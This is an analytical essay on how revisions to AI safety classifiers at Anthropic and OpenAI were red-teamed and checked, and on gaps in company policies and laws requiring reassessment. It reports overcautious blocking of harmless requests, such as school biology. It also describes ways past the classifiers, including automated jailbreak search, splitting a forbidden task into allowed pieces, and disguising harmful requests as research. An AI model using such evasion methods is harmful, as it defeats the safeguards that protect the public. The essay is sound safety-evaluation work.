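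The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. The exchange classifier and the cascade had almost the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but the cascade's vulnerabilities took less time to find, at 33 hours on average. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A developer could therefore report that the change left robustness the same, based on the vulnerability rate, or that it reduced robustness, based on discovery time.

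A more worrying footnote reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, although nobody in the programme did. The final system's clean result comes from the same kind of programme. It is good evidence that the system withstands the people who take part in bounties, but it doesn't show how the system would fare against more capable attackers.

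The new tests also weaken the case for treating old red-teaming results as a minimum. The 405 invited testers had spent over 3,000 hours on the original classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Against the later build of the same design, red-teamers found four, after 27 hours each on average by their own estimates. The build, questions and rewards all differed, so these results don't show that the design itself had become weaker. They are consistent with Anthropic's warning that attackers would improve with practice. If attackers do improve, evidence about a classifier can go out of date even when the classifier stays the same.

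Another part of the 2025 argument, that jailbreaks degrade the answers, has the same problem. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. The effect varied so much between only two attacks that past jailbreaks are a poor guide to how much the next one will reduce accuracy.

### Repeated rounds by government testers

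Government institutes can mount a more determined attack than most bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers before Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They later received newer versions, and found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment.

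Testing each new version lets testers use what they already know about the system while producing new evidence about that version. Anthropic gave the institutes prototypes, internal documents and the classifiers' scores during testing. It also gave them models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger safeguards. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

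Anthropic individually patched some of the weaknesses that red-teaming found, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak. A patch may leave most of the earlier evidence usable, while restructuring makes much of it obsolete.

In a later round, the institutes produced an effective universal jailbreak by starting from a less effective one and improving it automatically. This is a further limit on replay tests, because a new classifier may block an old attack but not an improved version of it.

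Anthropic's account supports the claim that government testers examined several versions and that Anthropic acted on what they found. But it gives no hours, success rates or version numbers, so readers can't tell whether later versions took longer to break, or whether the testers attacked the final version of each safeguard after the last fix.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing final check

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how the final version of a safeguard can go unverified after red-teaming. AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards before launch and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer agentic tasks. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final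 configuration because of "a configuration issue in the version provided".

The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the same account of AISI's findings but says the issue was in the "deployed version". If only AISI's copy was faulty, users had the updated safeguards, but those safeguards had not been independently checked. If the version that users had was faulty, some of the new protection may not have been working. OpenAI's wording suggests that only AISI's copy was faulty, and The Decoder may have paraphrased it loosely.

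In either case, the six-hour result describes safeguards that OpenAI later changed. It doesn't show that the launch version could be broken in six hours, and the updates alone don't show that breaking it would have taken longer.

OpenAI had some evidence about the launch version. In separate campaigns, outside red-teamers attacked the cyber safeguards while OpenAI adjusted them, and the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. The company reports the same for biology. These are replay results, so they show that OpenAI had fixed the known problems. OpenAI does not say that the final configuration blocked the jailbreak AISI found.

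### Every round found something

Three months later, AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and after each one OpenAI improved the system in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing attacks.

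OpenAI had made substantial changes since GPT-5.5. It had added classifiers that read the activations of the two larger GPT-5.6 models. It trained and tuned these classifiers separately for each model, which avoids reusing an old probe on a new model. OpenAI also says the cyber safeguards of the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure measures how much the safeguards block, and AISI's results show that a universal jailbreak can still defeat a much stricter system within hours.

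Unlike an attacker with only a normal account, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the language model that judges flagged content, and the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. Such an attacker would probably need longer. Comparing these rounds with the six hours for GPT-5.5 is also risky, because OpenAI doesn't say how much AISI could see in that test.

The fixes themselves seem to have worked on the attacks that prompted them. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia AI chip, searching for universal jailbreaks automatically. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

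| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI's fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its skill under this jailbreak. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks. Anthropic's expectation that jailbreaks would degrade answers came from work on chemical and biological weapons, and applying it to cyberattacks would be unsafe.

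The last row shows that OpenAI closed this gap. But OpenAI already knew the attack when it designed the fixes, so the fall to zero is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle the next attack. AISI's successive rounds of red-teaming are better evidence of that. Each fix produced a somewhat different system, and each time AISI found another way past the safeguards. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones.

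Given that pattern, AISI might well have found another universal jailbreak if it had been able to test GPT-5.5's final configuration. This is a guess based on a later model and on testers with extensive access.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June, while OpenAI kept adjusting the safeguards. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before the launch on 9 July. The organisations therefore tested a series of configurations over the month, and had the least time to test the last one, which included all the fixes. This will happen whenever developers fix safeguards during testing, unless they leave them unchanged for a final round.

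### What a clean regression test missed on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had collected many jailbreaks by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model it judged to have reached the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described regression tests to make sure that all jailbreaks from earlier testing remained covered, along with a new round of red-teaming.

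The system card reports three kinds of test on Astra together with its safeguards, and they gave different results:

- When OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, it found "no material regressions on the historical jailbreaks evaluated". None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a successful attack on ExploitBench.
- When it tried systematic variations on established attacks, none of those succeeded on the benchmark either.
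- When it searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks.

This is the most direct published evidence on how much replaying old attacks can show. Astra's safeguards passed tests using both the old attacks and variations on them, but were still vulnerable to jailbreaks that neither test had revealed. A developer that stopped after the regression test would have had an accurate result but might have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

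The new jailbreaks may have been hard to find. OpenAI's red-teamers could often see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one measured part of the automated search used the equivalent of about 200,000 A100 hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how long each took to find, so the results can't show whether Astra was harder to break than GPT-5.6. The model itself had also become better at refusing, with a refusal rate of 91.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the protection against old attacks may have come from the model rather than the classifiers.

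A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offers a cleaner comparison between versions. It measured how often the protected models refused biology requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, and how often they allowed harmless ones. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% for Astra, but the share of harmless requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means Astra turned away nearly five times as many harmless requests. The test counts the model's own refusals together with the classifiers' blocks, so it can't show which caused the change.

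Four private organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, an attack had to produce behaviour that the policies are meant to block, and OpenAI then assessed how much the attack reduced the model's abilities. This result is better than the private testers' findings on GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing doesn't include any rounds by AISI to set beside its repeated rounds, though some may have taken place.

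OpenAI added mitigations for the new jailbreaks it had found, which changed the safeguards again. It says it is still testing those mitigations against new and adapted attacks. It doesn't say whether the four private organisations tested before or after the change, so their clean result may apply to the safeguards that users received or to a slightly earlier version.

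## How were the 2026 revisions of Claude Fable 5's classifiers checked?

Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards three times in the two months after the model launched on 9 June 2026. It changed the cyber safeguards again on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Outside testers examined two of these four revisions, and Anthropic named no outside tester for the other two.

| Date | What changed | Effect on harmless requests | Outside testers named |
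|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Flagged requests about building frontier language models go openly to an Opus model | None stated | None |
| 1 July | New cyber classifier | More coding requests blocked | CAISI |
| 7 August | New rules and retraining for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | None |
| 1 September | New cyber safeguards, released with Fable 5.1 | Fewer wrongful blocks than Fable 5 had at launch | Three private organisations |

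### The evidence at launch

Outsiders had attacked the cyber classifiers before the launch. Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques.

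AISI's red-teamers got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that drew answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later they had extended it to longer tasks, where it sometimes got Fable 5 to complete several malicious steps but did not reliably get it to complete a whole task. AISI called these results interim and warned that the hours taken don't measure robustness, because it had needed time to adapt its methods. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's results fit that expectation for long tasks but not for single questions.

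Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the safeguards by using several agents together. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Posted examples alone can't settle such a dispute, because some answers may have come from the fallback model or contained nothing the classifiers should block.

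### A hidden safeguard becomes visible

Before the 11 June revision, Fable 5 secretly gave worse answers to requests about building frontier language models. The revision replaced those answers with an open fallback. In the system card's changelog, Anthropic lists the resulting edits but no new test of the safeguard, and doesn't say whether it changed the classifier that flags these requests.

The revision may have affected protection even if the classifier stayed the same. Someone trying to get around the safeguard now learns immediately when an attempt fails and can try another wording. When the safeguard was hidden, they might have worked for days with poor answers. The change also helps outside testers, who can now count flags instead of judging whether an answer is worse than it should be.

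### The suspension and the July cyber classifier

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

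Anthropic argued that these answers gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other developers, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. This is a good argument that these particular answers did little harm. But a technique that gets requests about easy vulnerabilities past the classifiers might also work for hard ones, and Anthropic compared the models only on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, though it doesn't describe testing the technique on harder targets.

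Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that in a very small fraction of cases Fable 5 may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Even a small failure rate matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

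The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. It doesn't measure how often the classifier catches other harmful requests, and it can't show whether retraining reopened an older gap. Anthropic also says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no false-positive rate, so customers couldn't tell how much inconvenience the extra protection would cause.

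CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards, so it could have noticed anything the update made worse. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't report how long the researchers spent testing, how often their attacks succeeded or whether the new version did better than the old one.

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. AISI's early jailbreak doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it had not reliably completed long tasks. But AISI was still improving it when Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic's announcement of the new classifier doesn't say whether it still worked.

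Anthropic also promised more independent testing. When someone identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them. For new models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5.

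Neither promise to the government clearly covers loosening an existing model's classifier because it blocks too many harmless requests. Five weeks later, Anthropic loosened the biology classifier for this reason.

### What a safety margin does

Anthropic considers the jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor because it believes they mostly let through requests inside Fable 5's safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, but the classifier blocks them anyway so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

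Shortly after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block. The list includes prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. Dual-use work can serve both attackers and defenders, such as professional testers. The classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and this makes up most of the safety margin. Anthropic doesn't intend to block ordinary debugging or patching, but some of it falls within the margin too. It warned that the classifiers might change over time.

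Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that rates the severity of cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, as Anthropic says of Amazon's technique. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner now detects it. The scale is therefore a poor measure of robustness, since the severity rating could fall as other tools improved even if the classifier kept failing in the same way.

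A developer can narrow the margin without letting through more requests that are clearly harmful. In another invented example, a biology classifier's scores for each type of request follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for harmless health questions, 6 for dual-use research and 8 for clearly harmful requests. A good disguise lowers a harmful request's score by 4 points. The classifier launches with a threshold of 1, which blocks most health questions.

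The developer could raise the threshold to 4, or keep it at 1 and retrain the classifier so that health questions score 3 points lower.

| Share of requests flagged | At launch | After raising the threshold | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless health questions | 84% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Dual-use research | Nearly 100% | 97.7% | Nearly 100% |
| Clearly harmful requests | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
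| Clearly harmful requests in disguise | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |

Both changes let through the same share of health questions, and both versions still catch almost every undisguised harmful request. But the higher threshold misses half of the disguised requests. At launch, the wide margin caught them even though the disguise made them look much less dangerous.

Retraining may not work as well as the last column suggests. If the classifier learns from the new rules that questions about lab results are harmless, attackers can disguise their requests as such questions. A disguise that lowered the retrained classifier's scores for harmful requests by 7 points would get half of those requests through.

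The developer could check whether a real revision kept the classifier's protection by counting negative flips on harmful and dual-use requests, with and without disguises, and by having red-teamers write new disguises that exploit the new exceptions.

### The August biology classifier

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic said this was because it worried that well-resourced groups might use the model for dangerous research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. Without special training, for example, Mythos-class models were better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions can help with gene therapy, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

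The broad block covered a good deal of school biology. AIChief reports that Fable 5 refused to discuss mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. Anthropic defended the block by saying that it let customers use the model's other abilities sooner. It later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The critics were right that many of the blocks protected nobody, but a block that is too broad is easier to notice and correct after release than one that is too narrow.

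Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the rules to define harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then created new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Users should now get far more answers from Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school biology. The classifier still blocks dual-use subjects, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research, according to Anthropic.

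Anthropic measured the 85% fall in biology fallbacks in its own testing. Harmful requests are so rare that this figure gives almost no information about how well the new classifier detects them. Suppose the old classifier flagged 900,000 biology requests, 100 of them harmful, and the new one flags 135,000 of the same requests, or 85% fewer, including all 100 harmful ones. If the new classifier missed all 100, it would flag 134,900, and the reduction would still round to 85%.

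Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It doesn't give a detection rate, so "generally" could mean 99% of such requests or 85%. It also doesn't describe the test prompts or name an outside tester. The outside experts commented on the changes, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they tried to get past the retrained classifier.

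There are still reasons to think that the revision reduced protection only slightly. Explaining a blood test is very different from designing a pathogen, and the most sensitive subjects remain blocked. At launch, Anthropic ran its older, narrower classifiers for biological and chemical weapons alongside the new broad one, and it doesn't mention changing the older ones in August. If they stayed in place, they could still block a request for help with a weapon that the broad classifier missed.

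The main worry is that attackers will disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, which Anthropic warns sophisticated actors do. Some legitimate work also looks dangerous. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A classifier with more detailed exceptions gives attackers more harmless-looking examples to copy.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses all its models together, doesn't cover the revision because its coverage ended on 15 July, about three weeks earlier. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the report but had not done so.

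Independent researchers could test the new biology classifier through an ordinary account after its release. But they had no evident way to run the old version for comparison, so anyone who hadn't saved results from before 7 August would have struggled to measure the difference.

### A more capable fallback model

By 7 August, the fallback model for flagged biology requests had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The launch-day argument that the fallback was safe, which Axios reported, relied on the limits of Opus 4.8, so Anthropic needs a new argument for Opus 5.

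Anthropic says that Opus 5 has less biological capability than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much, but its own results on one test suggest that the gap is small for some kinds of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of virology questions that include images, and experts average 0.221 on it. In results that Anthropic published in September, Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On an older version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful.

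A quiz can't measure how well a model helps with a long research project, and Mythos 5 may be much better at that. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards, but Anthropic treats it as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. In its August announcement, Anthropic doesn't mention testing Opus 5 on the requests that Fable 5's biology classifier flags.

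Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests even with Fable 5.1. In the Firefox test with safeguards off, Opus 5 produced a working attack in 52.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that if Anthropic had moved cyber requests to Opus 5 as well, any flagged request that got past Opus 5's own safeguards would have reached a model much better at producing attacks.

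### New cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1

Anthropic published far more about its September revision, which came with a new model and therefore a system card. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which people write and read. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, which computers run, because attackers are more likely to need those searches. Fable 5.1 may therefore openly allow some of what Amazon's technique had made Fable 5 do. Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon's examples used source code. If they did, a test that still counted them as harmful would record the new policy as a classifier failure.

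The new classifiers got the highest possible score on Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests. They also blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers had, though still more than Opus 5's. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic claimed a 60% reduction in false positives. Anthropic drew the defensive tasks from real traffic, which should make them more realistic than invented prompts, but a language model decided which sessions were purely defensive, so its mistakes could affect the result.

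To measure robustness, Anthropic had an automated attacker pursue goals such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker could call the protected model up to 400 times, saw when the safeguards blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it retested Fable 5 on the new set. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The comparison tests the model and its safeguards together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the classifiers.

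Three private organisations also tested Fable 5.1's safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks. One was permitted patching work, and in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller requests that the rules allow. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and in the other four the testers got one with help from a less capable model.

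Anthropic expects less capable models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1's help, but it doesn't report testing this. It is hard for a classifier to stop attackers who split up a task, because each request can be harmless on its own. Fable 5.1's safeguards did block requests that stated the overall goal. A policy that permits more defensive work also gives attackers more pieces to combine, so this kind of attack could become more useful as Anthropic reduces false positives.

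The other two organisations had less success. 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan obtained useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. In a separate set of tasks, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, which the new policy allows. It did not get Fable 5.1 to produce any working exploits.

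Anthropic's testing of biology safeguards was harder to judge. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards" as Fable 5, but did not specify in its summary whether that meant the launch version or the August revision. The summary lists classifiers among the protections against biological weapons but gives no detection rate for them. The system card has separate chapters on the coverage and robustness of the cyber classifiers, but its table of contents lists no equivalent for biology.

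Even if the biology classifier was identical, it was now protecting a different model. In long conversations about biological weapons, tested without the production classifiers or a system prompt, the new model gave appropriate responses less often than Mythos 5 had. A classifier that let through the same requests as before could therefore lead to more harmful answers, because the new model was somewhat less likely to refuse them. Anthropic says that the website's system prompt and its other safeguards help make up for the lower rate of appropriate responses.

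## Do company policies and laws require reassessment when a classifier changes?

Some rules require a developer to reassess risk when it releases a new or more capable model. They don't cover a change like Anthropic's August 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology classifier, which didn't change the model itself. Other rules require reassessment when something weakens the developer's argument that the risk is acceptable. Those can cover a classifier update, because the argument depends on what the classifier blocks.

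### Anthropic's 2025 monitoring plan

When Anthropic introduced its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in May 2025, it promised to reassess its whole safety argument at least once a year and to monitor seven things. One of the seven is "persistent changes in our safeguards". The others include new kinds of threat, universal jailbreaks that anyone can find online, credentials stolen from exempted customers, and whether the bug bounty pays enough to attract skilled attackers.

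If Anthropic learns of a meaningful change in any of these that "could materially affect the strength of the arguments in this report", its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the company's risk policy, has to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. A retrained classifier could trigger this rule even if no model had changed, because the report's argument relies on the classifier being hard to get past.

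Anthropic promised that the officer would consider all seven factors before the company deploys a novel model, or one that differs significantly from existing models in its capabilities or behaviour. The officer must also do this before the company puts an existing model on a novel product surface or offers a new form of access that makes safeguards harder to enforce, such as letting customers fine-tune the model. A new classifier, however, can go into service before any such review, and the officer investigates only if someone concludes that the change might matter.

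The plan also gives Anthropic few ways to reach that conclusion. To look for persistent changes, Anthropic planned to list the models deployed on each product and check whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response. This would reveal a product with no classifier, but it might not reveal a classifier that still runs but catches less. Anthropic also promised to use outside experts and usage data to check whether the classifiers cover all the relevant subjects. That check could reveal a weaker classifier, but the plan doesn't call for it after each update.

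Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. At that pace, a classifier could go through three or more versions during a thirty-day investigation, and the version that prompted the investigation might no longer be running by the end.

Anthropic can still test classifiers before it deploys them, and it evidently does. A non-binding plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, describes "rapid retraining, validation, and testing of classifiers" against newly discovered attack patterns and real-world scenarios. The plan doesn't mention checking whether the new version still stops attacks that the old one stopped. If Anthropic can't repair the classifier immediately, the plan provides for changing the model's prompt to reinforce the safety rules as a stopgap. That changes the safeguard configuration but not the model's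 weights or the classifier, so a rule about new models or new classifiers wouldn't cover it.

### What the 2026 policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Both triggers concern the model, so replacing every classifier would not have triggered an assessment. This made sense for judging what the model could do without safeguards, which classifiers don't affect, but not for judging how well the safeguards worked.

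Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all of Anthropic's publicly released models.

A new model can require an analysis sooner. If Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It has 30 days to do the same for certain models that it uses only internally. The policy has no similar rule for safeguards, so even replacing all the classifiers would not require a separate analysis.

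Two of the policy's general promises do apply to classifiers. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic has to keep to the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in later Risk Reports. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. This second promise doesn't cover temporary changes, but Anthropic still has to report the noteworthy ones and discuss how they affected overall risk. A Risk Report Anthropic published in 2026 has separate headings for changes to safeguards and real-time classifiers, so there is an obvious place in it to report a revised classifier.

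The timing requirements are much looser for a classifier change than for a new model. The August 2026 Risk Report came out a week after the biology revision but left it out, because the report only covered the period up to 15 July. If the next report takes the full six months, Anthropic will not have to account for the revision until mid-February 2027, about six months after users received it. For a change made on 16 July, seven months could have passed before Anthropic had to account for it.

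Anthropic also decides what is noteworthy, so a threshold raised slightly to reduce complaints might never appear in any report. A revision that removed 85% of biology fallbacks is surely noteworthy, and Anthropic announced it publicly at the time.

### A minimum standard for some classifiers

For existing chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers that are "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". For new kinds, it plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats keeping these protections as a unilateral commitment, one that Anthropic has made whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's own wording is less clear. In a footnote, it describes the column containing the standard as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, with no separate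 plans, but no other section of the policy repeats the standard.

A fixed minimum avoids the weakness in Sangfor's check, which can miss a gradual decline because it compares each version only with the one before.

But the minimum allows a large drop in robustness. Suppose the first classifiers took 30 hours to beat and the current ones take 150. A retrained version that took 35 hours would still meet the minimum, though an attacker could succeed more than four times as fast. If the company's latest safety case relied on the 150-hour result, the retrained version would undermine it.

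Anthropic doesn't specify how to measure robustness for this comparison, and the method could change the result. The 405 invited testers found no universal jailbreak in an early version of the classifiers, while four people in the later public challenge got answers to all eight questions. But the two groups faced different questions, and the people in the challenge may have been more skilled or practised. A new classifier could therefore look worse than the original because it faced better attackers. A fair test would need the same people to attack both versions, so Anthropic would have to keep the old one working.

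On a plain reading, the minimum also does not apply to the cyber classifiers, even though they are the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The policy sets out four thresholds for dangerous capabilities: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. If a Risk Report describes the cyber classifiers, however, the duty to report noteworthy changes would still apply to them.

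### Who checks

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive it along with the internal criticism. Outside review is mandatory only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need.

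About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that Anthropic failed to report a classifier change but would not assess whether the new classifier is as good as the old one.

Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation. Someone who trained a classifier and knew it had got worse could report it this way. But the policy sets no test that a new classifier has to pass, so the employee might struggle to show that anyone had broken a rule.

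### A gap that lasted eleven months

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed the 11-month gap in its contractors' biology safeguards that Constantin reported. The new rating was still no higher than "low".

The case shows that a safeguard problem can change Anthropic's assessment without a new model. It also shows how much depends on someone noticing the problem, since a deadline that starts when the company learns of a change has no effect before then. A yearly check could miss an 11-month fault that began after one check and ended before the next. The retroactive change suggests that an earlier rating had assumed protection that these conversations lacked.

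Planned classifier updates should be easier to catch because someone has to approve and deploy the new version, and a company can require testing first. Faults like those that affected the contractors don't go through approval, so only regular checks of what is running can find them. A company that uses only one of these methods will miss some important changes.

### Rules written with Europe and California in mind

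Developers of the most capable models also face legal requirements. According to GovAI, company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such laws might naturally share the frameworks' focus on models.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might follow these rules. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer and based it mainly on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with some material from SB 53. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either and doesn't represent METR's own recommendations.

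METR's hypothetical developer does a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. It repeats the assessment whenever there is a material change to the model's capabilities, tendencies, "configurations", tools or access, or to the "risk acceptance determination or its underlying assumptions".

The wording about underlying assumptions fits classifier updates better than the wording about the model's configuration, which may or may not cover a separate classifier. If a company accepted the risk of a release because its classifier blocked 95% of harmful requests and experts needed 30 hours to bypass it, both figures are assumptions behind that decision. Under this reading, an update that substantially lowered either figure would require a new assessment.

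A company can't fully tell whether a change is material without doing a large part of the assessment that the rule was supposed to trigger. It can rerun stored prompts to check whether a retrained classifier still blocks 95% of them, but only new attacks by people can show whether experts still need 30 hours to get past it. A company that doesn't run these tests has no evidence of a material change, and may conclude that it has nothing to reassess.

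For models, METR deals with this problem by adding quick, possibly automated evaluations. Its hypothetical developer runs them each time effective compute doubles, after every phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to new teams. The developer uses the results to help decide what further protection the model needs. Every item on METR's list concerns the model or access to it, but a developer could add "before any new classifier goes into service."

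METR's example also includes a full reassessment of the most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access haven't changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office. This exemption doesn't mention safeguards so, read literally, it would let a developer skip the reassessment after replacing all its classifiers, as long as the model stayed the same. The separate rule about material changes might still apply, but only if the developer judged the replacement material.

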